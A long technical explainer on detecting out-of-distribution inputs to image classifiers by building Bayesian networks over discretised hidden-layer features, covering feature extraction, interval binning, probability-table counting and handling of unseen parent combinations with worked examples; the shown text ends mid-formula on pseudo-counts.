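# Bayesian Networks over Discretised Neural Network Features for Detecting Unseen Inputs

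## What the method is for and the ideas it rests on

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. A classifier for handwritten digits has ten labels and none for "not a digit", so it labels a letter, a photograph of a horse or a screenful of static as a digit too. It also returns a confidence between 0 and 1, which is often high even for pictures that have little in common with the training data. People who rely on such a classifier in a car or a clinic therefore need a separate warning as soon as a picture arrives that is unlike the training data. One way to produce this warning is to summarise the trained network and its training data in a small probability model, called a Bayesian network, and check how probable the new picture is under that model.

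### Confident labels for unfamiliar inputs

A classifier's confidence on unfamiliar pictures depends on both the network and the pictures. Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, measured it for ordinary classifiers. Their digit classifier averaged 99.47% confidence on test digits and 82.18% on handwritten letters. A classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, averaged 97.98% on its test photographs and 84.22% on pictures of house numbers. But the digit classifier averaged only about 27% on uniform random noise (the minimum with ten labels is 10%), and a larger network for ImageNet, a collection with a thousand labels, averaged between 36% and 48% on pictures from five other collections. Even with those lower ImageNet averages, a confidence threshold that lets 95%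 of ordinary ImageNet pictures pass also passes between 53% and 72% of the pictures from the other collections.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) described this problem in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, writing that classifiers "often fail silently". Their digit classifier, which differs in design from the one above, averaged 83% confidence on uniform noise and 91% on Gaussian noise. They also found that confidence, though high on unfamiliar inputs, tends to be lower than on ordinary ones. They measured this difference with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen ordinary input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, where guessing gives 50%. The AUROC was 90% for digits against Gaussian noise and 85% for digits against typeface characters. Confidence alone is therefore a passable detector that needs no extra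 computation, and a more elaborate monitor is worth building only if it catches inputs that confidence misses.

The high numbers come from how a classifier computes confidence. The last layer produces one score per label, and the softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total, which turns a modest lead in score into a large lead in confidence. Roughly, the lead grows with the input's distance from the boundary between two labels, but it has no fixed relation to the input's distance from the training data. *Safer Classification by Synthesis* (2017) illustrates this with squares on one side of a line and circles on the other. A point far out on the circles' side gets a high confidence for "circle" even if there are no circles near it. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*,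 showed that a very common type of network almost always gives high confidence far from its training data. However, pixel values are bounded, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that such bounds keep confidence from rising arbitrarily high.

### What counts as unfamiliar

An out-of-distribution input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Alshareef (2023), in *A Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks Using Bayesian Network Abstraction*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Liverpool, gives the example of a self-driving car that encounters heavy fog when the training images contained none. *COMBOOD* (2026), which describes a detector for image classifiers, defines the ideal monitor as a function *g*(*x*) that equals 1 if the image *x* comes from the distribution behind the training images and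 0 otherwise. Nobody can compute this function, because the training images are only a sample from that distribution, so practical monitors use an estimate and a threshold instead.

Distribution shift, by contrast, is a property of a whole stream of inputs. Suppose a digit reader, trained on all ten digits in equal numbers, begins to receive almost nothing but sevens. Each seven is ordinary and only the proportions have changed, so a monitor that checks each input separately will miss the shift. A week of fog would both shift the distribution and make the individual inputs unusual.

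An adversarial example is an ordinary input with a small change computed to make the classifier return a wrong label. Alshareef reproduces a case in which a barely perceptible change to a picture of a traffic light yields the label "lipstick". Such a picture is adversarial because of how it was made, and a monitor may or may not flag it as unusual.

A classifier can also mislabel inputs from its training distribution, such as a sloppy 4 that it labels as a 9. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, argue that catching such errors is a structurally different task from catching out-of-distribution inputs, and report that detectors designed for out-of-distribution inputs consistently do worse than plain confidence at spotting mistakes. A flag from an out-of-distribution monitor therefore doesn't prove that the label is wrong, and many wrong labels will go unflagged.

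### Layers, activations and hidden features

A neural network consists of layers of computing units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the preceding layer, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and in most layers passes the sum through a non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the network labels most of the training data correctly.

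A neuron's activation is the value it computes for a given input. In *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues, who introduced the Bayesian network method, read this value before the non-linear function is applied, so that negative values are kept. They use the word "activation" only for the value after the function. Their running example is a small network that classifies 28 × 28 pixel pictures of digits. Its first layer computes 26 × 26 × 8 = 5,408 activations, a later layer computes 42, and the output layer computes ten, one per digit. The network has about 228,000 weights and constants and labels about 98% of its validation pictures correctly.

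Each picture thus produces 5,460 numbers, far too many to tabulate. A hidden feature condenses all the activations of a layer into one number. One example is a principal component, a weighted sum of the activations whose weights follow a direction in which the training data vary strongly. Two or three such features then represent the layer, with some loss of information.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a directed acyclic graph, which is to say a set of nodes joined by arrows that never lead back to where they started. The nodes are variables. If an arrow runs from *A* to *B*, then *A* is a parent of *B*. A node without parents has a table with the probability of each of its values. A node with parents has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each value for every combination of the parents' values. The joint probability of all the variables is the product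 of these entries, one per node:

*P*(*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ) = *P*(*X*₁ | parents of *X*₁) × … × *P*(*X*ₙ | parents of *X*ₙ)

Two nodes are enough to show how this becomes a monitor. Let *A* be a hidden feature of one layer and *B* a hidden feature of the next, each with a low and a high interval, and suppose there are 1,000 training inputs. *A* is low for 700 of them, and 630 of those have *B* low. *A* is high for the other 300, and all 300 have *B* high. The tables are then:

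| Interval of *A* | Probability of *A* | *B* low, given *A* | *B* high, given *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| high | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |

An input with both features low has probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. An input with *A* high and *B* low has probability 0.3 × 0 = 0. Neither interval is rare by itself, since 30% of the training inputs have *A* high and 63% have *B* low, but the two never occurred together. A monitor that checked *A* and *B* separately would therefore not flag this input.

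The product is exact for two connected nodes, but with more nodes it relies on the independence assumptions implied by missing arrows. The Liverpool networks have no arrows between features of the same layer, so the formula treats those features as independent given the features of the preceding chosen layer. This may well be false for a particular classifier, in which case the product can be positive for a combination that no training input produced.

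The method uses probabilities even though a trained classifier of this kind is deterministic, meaning that the activations of one layer determine those of the next. Reducing a layer's activations to a few intervals discards so much information that the same intervals in one layer can occur with different intervals in the next, and the tables give the frequencies. These probability distributions are over features, and the neural network's weights stay fixed, unlike in a Bayesian neural network, which puts distributions on the weights.

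### The procedure in outline

The developer chooses a few layers of a trained classifier and records their activations on the training data. The developer then extracts a few hidden features from each layer and divides each feature's range into intervals, optionally adding two extended intervals for values below and above all those seen in training. Each feature becomes a node in the Bayesian network, with arrows from each feature of one chosen layer to every feature of the next. To fill in the probability tables, the developer counts how often the training inputs fall into each interval of a feature, for every combination of intervals of the features in the preceding chosen layer. At run time, the monitor uses a new input's activations to find the interval of each feature, looks up one entry per table and multiplies the entries. It flags the input if the product is zero or very low. In Berthier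 and colleagues' example for the small digit classifier, six nodes with two values each replace the 5,460 activations.

### The 2021 proposal and its aims

Nicolas Berthier, Amany Alshareef, Sven Schewe and Xiaowei Huang of the University of Liverpool proposed the method in March 2021 with James Sharp of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. They implemented it in DeepConcolic, a tool for testing neural networks. "Concolic" combines "concrete" and "symbolic" because the tool alternates between running a network on actual inputs and solving constraints to construct new ones.

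One aim of the method is to scale to large neural networks and datasets. Methods that verify or test a network by examining its internals usually need more computation as the number of neurons or parameters grows. Most also process inputs one at a time, which adds further computation when the dataset is large. A Bayesian network with a handful of nodes summarises the classifier and the dataset together.

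The other motive had to do with meaning. Berthier and colleagues hypothesise that neurons are the minimal syntactic units of a network and features the minimal semantic ones, and that a neuron has no clear meaning by itself. This is open to doubt for the features that the method actually extracts. A principal component is a direction in which activations vary a lot, and it need not correspond to a loop, a stroke or anything else a person would name. Monitoring needs only the weaker claim that unfamiliar inputs produce combinations of feature values that the training inputs did not, whatever the features mean. Whether they do so often enough to be useful is an empirical question, because an input can be very strange in ways that the chosen features do not capture.

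Berthier and colleagues proposed using the Bayesian network for explanation, run-time monitoring and test generation. For explanation, an analyst fixes the value of one node and sees how the probabilities of the others change, for instance which labels become likely given a feature of an early layer. For monitoring, the operator checks the probability of each input as it arrives, and can also build a second set of probability tables from recent inputs and compare it with the original to detect a shift. For test generation, the tables show which intervals and combinations a set of test inputs leaves out, and DeepConcolic tries to construct inputs that cover them.

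Run-time monitoring is the use that matters here, but the 2021 paper's experiments all concern test generation. Evidence on monitoring came later, mainly from a 2022 workshop paper led by Alshareef on how the network's probabilities change under perturbed features and adversarial inputs. Alshareef then continued this work in the thesis.

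## Turning layer activations into discrete features

Choosing layers, extracting hidden features and dividing them into intervals all discard information. Some of this loss is deliberate, because the probability tables have to stay small, but a monitor can flag an input only if something unusual about it remains after all three steps.

### Which layers to monitor

Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Latent Features in Neural Networks* (2022), built Bayesian networks for two classifiers, one for CIFAR-10 and one for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each classifier has more than 15 layers, of which they chose three. Two of these directly follow a block of convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across the picture and computes one value per position. A pooling layer then shrinks the result by keeping only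 the largest value in each small window, and the monitor reads its output. The remaining choice is a dense layer, in which every neuron takes input from the whole preceding layer, a few steps before the classifier's output. The layer sizes come from Alshareef's thesis:

| Chosen layer | Values per MNIST digit | Values per CIFAR-10 photograph | Hidden features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling after the first convolution block | 12 × 12 × 32 = 4,608 | 14 × 14 × 32 = 6,272 | 3 |
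| Pooling after the second convolution block | 4 × 4 × 64 = 1,024 | 5 × 5 × 64 = 1,600 | 3 |
| Late dense layer | 200 | 512 | 3 |
| Total | 5,832 | 8,384 | 9 |

The stated reason for the choice is "a belief that the activation values at these layers capture relevant patterns". Spreading the layers out seems reasonable, because early layers tend to represent simple features such as edges, and deeper layers tend to represent shapes. Fog would alter the edges and so affect early layers, while an unfamiliar object made of ordinary edges might look normal until a deeper layer. But the experiments on adversarial inputs all use the same three layers, so they can't show whether others would work better. A year earlier, Berthier and colleagues generated tests for the two dense layers of much smaller digit classifiers.

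Skipping layers has a cost. Two convolutional layers lie between the two pooling layers of the digit classifier, and the monitor never reads them. Pooling then removes some of what they computed. A window with the values 5, 5, 5 and 5 and a window with the values 5, 0, 0 and 0 both become a single 5. If the training pictures only ever produced the second pattern, the first would be a sign of an unfamiliar picture, and the pooled value hides it. (The label can't depend on the difference, because every later layer receives the same 5.)

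The gaps also weaken the relationship between the features of neighbouring chosen layers. The same parent combination probably occurs with a wider range of intervals than it would if the layers were adjacent, so the tables have fewer zero entries. Because none of the three layers is the output layer, the Bayesian network contains no labels, so a picture with familiar features passes even if the neural network gives it a label that never occurred with those features in training.

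Berthier and colleagues' 2021 definition uses values before the non-linear function, but the later experiments may have used different ones. In the 2022 classifiers, the chosen layers come after ReLU, so the monitor apparently used the values after it. ReLU turns both −0.1 and −50 into zero, so an image that drives a neuron far below its usual range would stand out under the 2021 definition but not in these experiments.

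### Condensing a layer into a few numbers

The first step is to flatten each training input's activations at a chosen layer into a single row. Alshareef and colleagues used 20,000 training inputs per Bayesian network, so the first chosen layer of the digit classifier gives a table of 20,000 rows and 4,608 columns. Later steps don't use the activations' positions in the original grid, so shuffling the columns would leave the resulting features unchanged.

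In Alshareef's description, the developer then scales each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The division keeps neurons with large values from dominating the features, but it also scales up neurons that hardly vary, including their noise, so that they count as much as those that vary a lot. The 2021 software supports principal component analysis with or without scaling. In either case, a new input must go through the same transformation, using the means and standard deviations of the training data.

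A linear extraction method then computes the features as

*f* = *xW* + *B*

where *x* is the row of *H* activations, *W* is a matrix with *H* rows and *L* columns, and *B* is a row of *L* constants. Each of the *L* features is thus a weighted sum of all the activations plus a constant. For the first chosen layer of the digit classifier, *H* is 4,608 and *L* is 3, which makes 13,824 weights. The extraction methods differ in how they choose these weights.

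Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses them to capture as much variance as possible. The first component is the direction along which the training data vary most, the second is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. To find them, one centres the data, computes the covariance matrix and takes its eigenvectors:

Σ = *X*ᵀ*X* / (*M* − 1),  Σ*w* = λ*w*

Here *X* is the table of centred activations, *M* is the number of training inputs, *w* is a direction and λ is the variance along it. The developer keeps the directions with the largest λ. No other three directions give a linear reconstruction of the training activations with a smaller squared error. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021), which documents the DeepConcolic tool, lists PCA as the default, together with an incremental version that needs less memory.

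Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for features that are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the others. Principal components are only uncorrelated, so they have no linear relationship, but one could still be large whenever another is far from zero in either direction. ICA first whitens the activations, rotating and rescaling them so that they are uncorrelated and have unit variance. It then searches for the directions in which the data look least Gaussian. A mixture of independent quantities usually looks more Gaussian than the quantities themselves, so these directions are the best guess at the unmixed quantities. Possible measures of how far the data are from Gaussian include kurtosis, which reflects how heavy the tails are, and negentropy, which is zero for a Gaussian and positive for any other distribution.

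In theory, ICA suits the Bayesian network better than PCA, because the network treats the features of the first chosen layer, which have no parents, as independent. In practice the difference may be small. During whitening, common implementations keep only the directions of greatest variance, one for each feature the developer wants. ICA then re-mixes the same principal components that PCA would keep, so it loses the same information. This might be one reason Alshareef and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between extraction methods, though it wouldn't explain why kernel PCA did no better or worse.

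Kernel PCA also maximises variance, but after an implicit non-linear transformation of the activations. Alshareef and colleagues used a radial basis function kernel, which defines the similarity of two inputs with activations *x* and *y* as exp(−γ‖*x* − *y*‖²). This equals 1 for identical activations and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the constant γ. Each feature of a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs, plus a constant. These features can follow curved patterns that no single straight direction captures.

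If an input's activations are far from those of every training input, all the similarities are close to zero and the kernel PCA features approach fixed values. Those values may well lie in the range seen in training, so a monitor could miss the input. A linear feature, by contrast, keeps growing as the activations move along its direction. Kernel PCA is also slower, because the monitor has to compare each new input with the stored training inputs.

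### Why the original method is linear

The 2021 paper restricts itself to linear maps because of test generation. To test a particular interval, DeepConcolic searches for a picture that lands in it and differs as little as possible from an existing test picture, where "difference" means the largest change to any one pixel. A linear-programming solver does the search, and it accepts only linear equations and inequalities. If the target interval runs from *a* to *b* and the feature is a weighted sum of activations, the target becomes

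*a* ≤ *xWⱼ* + *Bⱼ* < *b*

where *Wⱼ* and *Bⱼ* are the weights and the constant of that feature. These are two linear inequalities, which the tool adds to the constraints that describe the classifier itself. A kernel PCA feature would put sums of exponentials in their place, and the solver could not handle them.

A monitor only evaluates the features of a given picture and doesn't construct anything, so it can use any function that applies to new inputs. A developer who only wants a monitor can therefore drop the restriction to linear techniques. Berthier and colleagues say that some non-linear techniques are adequate for building the Bayesian network. One that they mention, t-SNE, seems unsuitable for a monitor because it arranges a fixed set of points on a map for viewing and, in its standard form, gives no rule for placing a new point.

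### Differences that never reach the features

PCA ranks directions by how much the training data vary along them. This is sensible for summarising the training data but may work poorly for finding inputs that are unlike them.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, with activations *a* and *b*. Over the training data, both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The first principal component is then (*a* + *b*)/√2, with a variance of 1.9, and the second is (*a* − *b*)/√2, with a variance of 0.1. A developer who wants one feature keeps the first, which accounts for 95% of the total variance. Now consider an input with *a* = 2 and *b* = −2. Its first component is 0, the average, but its second is 2.83, about nine standard deviations from the mean. Each activation is only two standard deviations from its own mean, so the input is clearly unusual only in the second component,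 which the developer dropped.

The direction of least variance was the informative one here because the training data hardly vary along it, so even a modest departure would stand out. In the extreme case, a neuron is zero for every training input, and PCA gives it a weight of exactly zero in every component with positive variance. An unfamiliar picture could then activate this neuron strongly without changing the features. With three features for 4,608 activations, the layer's activations could move in 4,605 independent directions without affecting the features.

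Without testing, it is hard to say how often real pictures change the activations only in unmonitored directions. Most unfamiliar pictures probably change them in many directions at once, including the monitored ones, and a difference missing from one layer's features may show up in the next chosen layer. Alshareef notes that using the Bayesian network to assess a classifier's reliability would probably require measuring the information lost. A developer can at least start with the share of variance that the kept components explain, but a high share is weak reassurance, as the 95% in the example shows.

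One possible remedy is to give each layer an extra feature that measures the distance between its activations and their reconstruction from the kept components. For the strange input above, this distance is 2.83, compared with a typical value of about 0.32 in training. The extra feature is not linear, so it wouldn't suit the test generator, but a monitor could divide it into intervals like any other feature. This would add one node per layer to the Bayesian network and make its probability tables larger.

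### Cutting the range

The intervals must cover every possible value without overlapping. Berthier and colleagues use right-open intervals, which include their lower boundary but not their upper one, so a value on a boundary belongs to the interval above. They describe several ways to place the boundaries:

- Equal-width bins divide the distance between the smallest and largest training values into *k* intervals of the same width.
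- Equal-count bins place the boundaries so that each of the *k* intervals holds about the same number of training values.
- The density method draws a smooth curve of how common each value is and puts boundaries at its low points.

The smooth curve is a kernel density estimate, which puts a small bell curve on each training value and adds the curves up. Boundaries fall where the estimate crosses a chosen threshold, *d*_min, and at any prominent local minimum above it. The number of intervals therefore depends on the data. The method draws on DeepGauge, an earlier tool that tests a neural network by looking for ranges of neuron values that do not occur in the training data.

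Extended intervals, one on each side of the training range, can supplement equal-width or equal-count intervals. Without them, the outermost ordinary intervals have to stretch to infinity so that every new value falls in an interval. According to *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks*, DeepConcolic uses two intervals per feature by default and adds extended intervals only if the user switches them on.

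Take a feature with the ten training values 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 40, where 40 is an outlier. Five equal-width bins have boundaries at 8, 16, 24 and 32 and hold 8, 1, 0, 0 and 1 values. Five equal-count bins hold two values each, with boundaries at 1.5, 3.5, 5.5 and 7.5 if one places them halfway between neighbouring values. For the density method, let each bell curve have a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the share of training values in the interval where a new value of 20 or 60 would land:

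| Way of cutting | New value 20 | New value 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal width | 0 | 0.1 |
| Equal width, extended | 0 | 0 |
| Equal count | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Equal count, extended | 0.2 | 0 |
| Density, *d*_min = 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Density, *d*_min = 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The value 60 is far above every training value. Extended intervals place it in an empty interval, where it gets a zero. Without them, it shares an interval with the outlier and gets the same score as any other value there. The value 20 lies inside the training range, in the wide gap between 8 and 40, so extended intervals don't help detect it. Equal-width bins catch it because two of them happen to be empty, but equal-count bins miss it because their top interval runs from 7.5 to 40.

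The density method can detect both new values, but only with a suitable threshold. At *d*_min = 0.02, the density curve rises above the threshold around the main group and again around the outlier, so the gap between them, from about 9.3 to 38.8, becomes a separate interval. At *d*_min = 0.05, the small bump around 40 stays below the threshold, so everything above 8.5 forms one interval. That interval contains the outlier, so neither new value gets a zero.

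Extended intervals cause few false alarms. If a new input comes from the same distribution as *n* training inputs, the chance that it falls outside their range on a given feature is at most about 2/(*n* + 1), whatever the shape of the distribution. With 20,000 training inputs and nine features, less than 0.1% of ordinary inputs would fall outside the range on any feature. This estimate assumes that the classifier treats new inputs just as it treats its training inputs, which is not quite true. The main weakness is that a single training input sets each end of the range, so one corrupted training picture, such as the one that produced the value 40, can widen the range enough to include many strange inputs.

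With equal-count bins, every interval holds the same share of the training data, so no interval is rare by itself. With equal-width bins, an interval near the end of the range can be rare. The features of the first chosen layer have no parents, so under equal-count binning each of their ordinary intervals has probability 1/*k*, and these features contribute the same factor to the joint probability of every input within the training range. They can still affect this probability as parents of the features in the next chosen layer.

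All the methods discard the position of a value within its interval. With the equal-count bins above, 7.4 and 7.6 fall into different intervals, while 7.6 and 39 share one. The tables also don't record which intervals are close to each other, so a value just outside the expected interval can get the same probability as one far from it. More intervals would give finer distinctions, but the tables would grow quickly and each entry would have fewer training inputs. Alshareef and colleagues tried five and ten intervals, by equal width and by equal count, with and without extended intervals, and report that the choice of discretisation visibly affected their results.

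None of these strategies uses the training labels. The boundaries depend only on how the feature values are distributed, so a boundary may split the sevens between two intervals while ones and nines share one. This isn't obviously a defect for detecting unfamiliar inputs, since the monitor checks whether a combination of values is familiar, not which digit it belongs to.

### Intervals or a fitted curve

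A developer could avoid discretising the features by fitting a probability curve to each one, and the Gaussian is the usual first choice. It needs only a mean and a standard deviation, and its density varies smoothly across values, but its shape may not match the feature's actual distribution.

In *Why CNN Features Are not Gaussian*, Chapman and Farvardin examined how the activations of convolutional neural networks are distributed. They recorded activations at several depths in ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and VGG-19 on four image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, and fitted five kinds of distribution to them. After the first layer, the uniform and Gaussian distributions fit very poorly. The gamma and Weibull distributions, which can have much longer upper tails, fit best. The tails generally grew longer with depth, although on MNIST and CIFAR-10 they shortened sharply in the last layer.

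A Gaussian monitor raises false alarms when a feature's distribution has a long tail. For example, an exponential distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 has a moderately long tail. About one value in 400 exceeds 6, so 20,000 training inputs would include about 50 such values. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation gives a probability of about one in 3.5 million, so the monitor would treat ordinary inputs as nearly impossible. Intervals avoid this problem because their probabilities come from counting training inputs, which requires no assumption about the distribution's shape.

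Chapman and Farvardin also found that the classifier's accuracy collapsed when they removed the highest activations, but removing low ones did little harm. A large activation is thus often a sign that the network has detected something it was trained to detect. This is a problem for any monitor that treats extreme values as evidence of an unfamiliar input. An unfamiliar picture might produce no large activations. Its values would then fall in the low part of the range, where many values lie, and only an unusual combination of them could reveal it.

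Long tails also make it harder to choose intervals. In the exponential example, the largest of 20,000 values would typically be around 10. The lowest of five equal-width bins would hold almost nine in ten training inputs, so the feature would hardly distinguish between ordinary pictures. Five equal-count bins would divide the crowded part well, but the top bin would run from 1.6 to about 10. If tails change with depth, the best way to set the bins may also change from layer to layer. Berthier and colleagues had already suspected that a layer's function and depth should guide the choice, and their software allows a different strategy for each layer.

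The findings don't apply directly to the Liverpool method. Chapman and Farvardin studied individual activations, whereas a principal component is a weighted sum of hundreds or thousands of them, and such sums can be closer to Gaussian than their parts. But they also found that many pairs of activations become strongly correlated at the top of their ranges, which weakens that effect. Even if principal components have long tails, that is a reason to avoid a Gaussian, not fitted curves in general. A Weibull distribution, for example, has only two parameters and also gives graded scores. Intervals also fit directly into probability tables, where the monitor can look up combinations of features across layers.

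### Codebooks and sparse features

The rest of the procedure does not depend on PCA. Berthier and colleagues largely treat feature extraction as a black box and say their framework works with any technique. Two other ways of summarising activations seem like natural candidates because their output is already discrete or nearly so.

A codebook is a fixed list of typical activation patterns learned from the training data. Each new input gets the number of the pattern closest to its activations, so no range has to be divided into intervals. One node with 125 patterns would take up as much room in a table as three features with five intervals each, but its values would lie where the training data are, and it would not require assuming that features within a layer are independent. Because even a very strange input has a closest pattern, the monitor would need a maximum distance beyond which it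 assigns an extra "none of these" value. This value would serve the same purpose as the extended intervals.

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that converts the activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are above zero for any one input. Each feature can be discretised into two intervals, zero and above zero, and these features are often easier to interpret than principal components. The Bayesian network's probability tables can't accommodate thousands of features, so the developer would have to select a handful, and unfamiliar inputs that show up only in the others would go undetected. The autoencoder's reconstruction error could serve as an additional feature, much like the reconstruction error from PCA.

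## Building the Bayesian network and filling its tables

After discretisation, each training input is represented by a short list of intervals, one per hidden feature. The Bayesian network summarises these lists in a few probability tables. The developer decides in advance which features to connect and uses the training data only to estimate the probabilities in the tables.

### Nodes and arrows

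Berthier and colleagues draw arrows only between neighbouring chosen layers, from every feature in one layer to every feature in the next, so three layers with three features each give nine nodes and 18 arrows. The features of the first chosen layer have no parents because the picture is not part of the graph.

An arrow allows one feature to depend on another but does not require it. If a feature's probabilities are the same for every interval of the parent, the arrow is unnecessary, but it does no harm beyond making the table larger. Leaving an arrow out is the stronger assumption, because it rules out a direct dependence even if one exists in the data. The joint probabilities are therefore accurate only if features in the same layer, or in non-adjacent layers, have little direct dependence on each other.

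### Counting

Let *N* be the number of training inputs, and let *N*(…) be the number that satisfy the condition in brackets. For a feature *f* of the first chosen layer, the probability of interval *k* is the share of training inputs that fall into it:

*P*(*f* = *k*) = *N*(*f* = *k*) / *N*

For a feature *g* of a later layer, the developer does the same separately for each parent combination *c*:

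*P*(*g* = *k* | *c*) = *N*(*g* = *k* and *c*) / *N*(*c*)

With two features in each of two layers, the joint probability is

*P*(*f*₁, *f*₂, *g*₁, *g*₂) = *P*(*f*₁) × *P*(*f*₂) × *P*(*g*₁ | *f*₁, *f*₂) × *P*(*g*₂ | *f*₁, *f*₂)

A third chosen layer would add one factor per feature, each conditional on *g*₁ and *g*₂ but not on *f*₁ or *f*₂.

Alshareef writes each count as a sum over the training set, where each input adds 1 if it satisfies the condition and 0 otherwise. Computing the counts takes one pass through the data and no iterative training. The resulting fractions are the maximum-likelihood values, meaning that no other table entries would make the training data more probable under the same graph.

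Berthier and colleagues state as a lemma that every input in the dataset used to fill the tables has a joint probability above zero, because each of these inputs added at least 1 to every count that its own probability depends on. Combinations of feature values that never occurred in the dataset can also have a positive probability, and the number of such combinations largely determines how much a monitor misses.

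### A worked example

Suppose there are 1,000 training inputs, two features *f*₁ and *f*₂ in the first chosen layer, and two features *g*₁ and *g*₂ in the second. Each feature has a low interval (L) and a high one (H). For the pair (*f*₁, *f*₂), the combination LL occurs 400 times, LH 100 times, HL never and HH 500 times.

Half of the inputs have *f*₁ low, and 400 have *f*₂ low, so the tables of the first layer are:

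| Feature | L | H |
|---|---|---|
| *f*₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *f*₂ | 0.4 | 0.6 |

In the second layer, *g*₁ is low for all 400 of the LL inputs, 50 of the LH inputs and 100 of the HH inputs. *g*₂ is low for 300, 0 and 250 of them. Dividing by the number of inputs in each row gives both conditional tables, shown here side by side:

| (*f*₁, *f*₂) | Training inputs | *g*₁ = L | *g*₁ = H | *g*₂ = L | *g*₂ = H |
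|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL | 400 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| LH | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| HL | 0 | 0/0 | 0/0 | 0/0 | 0/0 |
| HH | 500 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An input with all four features low has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 × 0.75 = 0.15. An input with the intervals (L, H, L, L) has probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0 = 0, because *g*₂ was never low when *f*₁ was low and *f*₂ was high.

This last zero comes from 100 training inputs. If the true probability were above 3%, the chance of seeing no cases in 100 inputs would be below 5%. If the LH row had held only two inputs, the same zero would be compatible, by the same 5% standard, with a true probability as high as 78%. The probability table is the same either way, so a developer should store the row counts with it.

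### Parent combinations that never occurred

The formula gives no probability for the HL row. No training input had *f*₁ high and *f*₂ low, so the numerator and denominator are both zero. Alshareef's counting formulas don't include a rule for this case.

The first layer's tables don't catch such an input, because they treat *f*₁ and *f*₂ as independent. The Bayesian network gives HL a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, the same as LL, which occurred 400 times.

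The monitor needs some number for the empty row, and an obvious choice is to fill it uniformly, with 0.5 everywhere. To compare the result with the data, suppose that *g*₁ and *g*₂ are both low for 50 of the HH inputs. This settles how often every combination occurred:

| (*f*₁, *f*₂, *g*₁, *g*₂) | Share of training inputs | Probability in the Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| L, L, L, L | 0.30 | 0.15 |
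| L, L, L, H | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| L, H, L, H | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| L, H, H, H | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| H, H, L, L | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| H, H, L, H | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| H, H, H, L | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| H, H, H, H | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| H, L, then any of the four pairs | 0 | 0.05 each |

The combination (H, L, L, L) never occurred but gets a probability of 0.05, higher than the 0.03 for (H, H, L, L), which occurred 50 times. A threshold high enough to flag the four HL combinations would also flag every combination with probability 0.05 or less, and these account for 20% of the training inputs.

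The example exaggerates the effect somewhat because it has only two intervals per feature. With five intervals and three features in the next layer, the three uniform rows together contribute a factor of 0.2³ = 0.008. Ordinary inputs will often have larger factors, so an unseen parent combination would lower the joint probability, though possibly no more than a moderately unusual ordinary input would.

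Uniform filling can also stop the extended intervals from revealing out-of-range values. Suppose an input has an unseen parent combination, and a feature in the next layer takes a value far beyond anything in training. If the parent combination were familiar, the extended interval containing that value would have probability zero. In a uniform row with seven intervals, it has probability 1/7.

The gap distorts other quantities too. Berthier and colleagues define the marginal probability of an interval in a later layer as its probability without any knowledge of the other features, and note that one can compute it from the conditional tables. In the example, *g*₂ is low for 550 of the 1,000 training inputs, a share of 0.55, but the Bayesian network with a uniform HL row gives 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.40. Each non-empty row is correct, but the independence assumption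 gives the rows the wrong weights.

### Raising an alarm for an empty row

The simplest remedy is to flag any input whose parent combination has a count of zero. In the example, this flags all four HL combinations and no training inputs. It uses only the row counts and leaves the graph unchanged.

The price is false alarms for ordinary combinations that happened not to occur in training. A standard approximation, the Good–Turing estimate, puts the chance that a new ordinary input has an unseen combination at about

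(number of combinations seen exactly once) / *N*

If 60 parent combinations occurred exactly once among 20,000 training inputs, for instance, about 0.3% of ordinary inputs would trigger this alarm. The developer can estimate this false-alarm rate from the training counts before using the monitor. The rate rises with the number of intervals and features.

This check doesn't cover the last chosen layer. Its features have no children in the network, so no table has a row for their combinations. An unusual combination there can lower the joint probability only through the separate tables of the individual features. A developer can extend the check to this layer by also listing the combinations that occurred in it.

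### Adding pseudo-counts

Another common remedy for zeros is to pretend that every interval occurred a few more times than it did. The artificial intelligence textbook ArtInt gives the general formula. If interval *i* has *nᵢ* training inputs and a pseudo-count of *cᵢ*, its probability is

(*cᵢ* + *nᵢ*) / (sum of all *cⱼ* + *nⱼ*)

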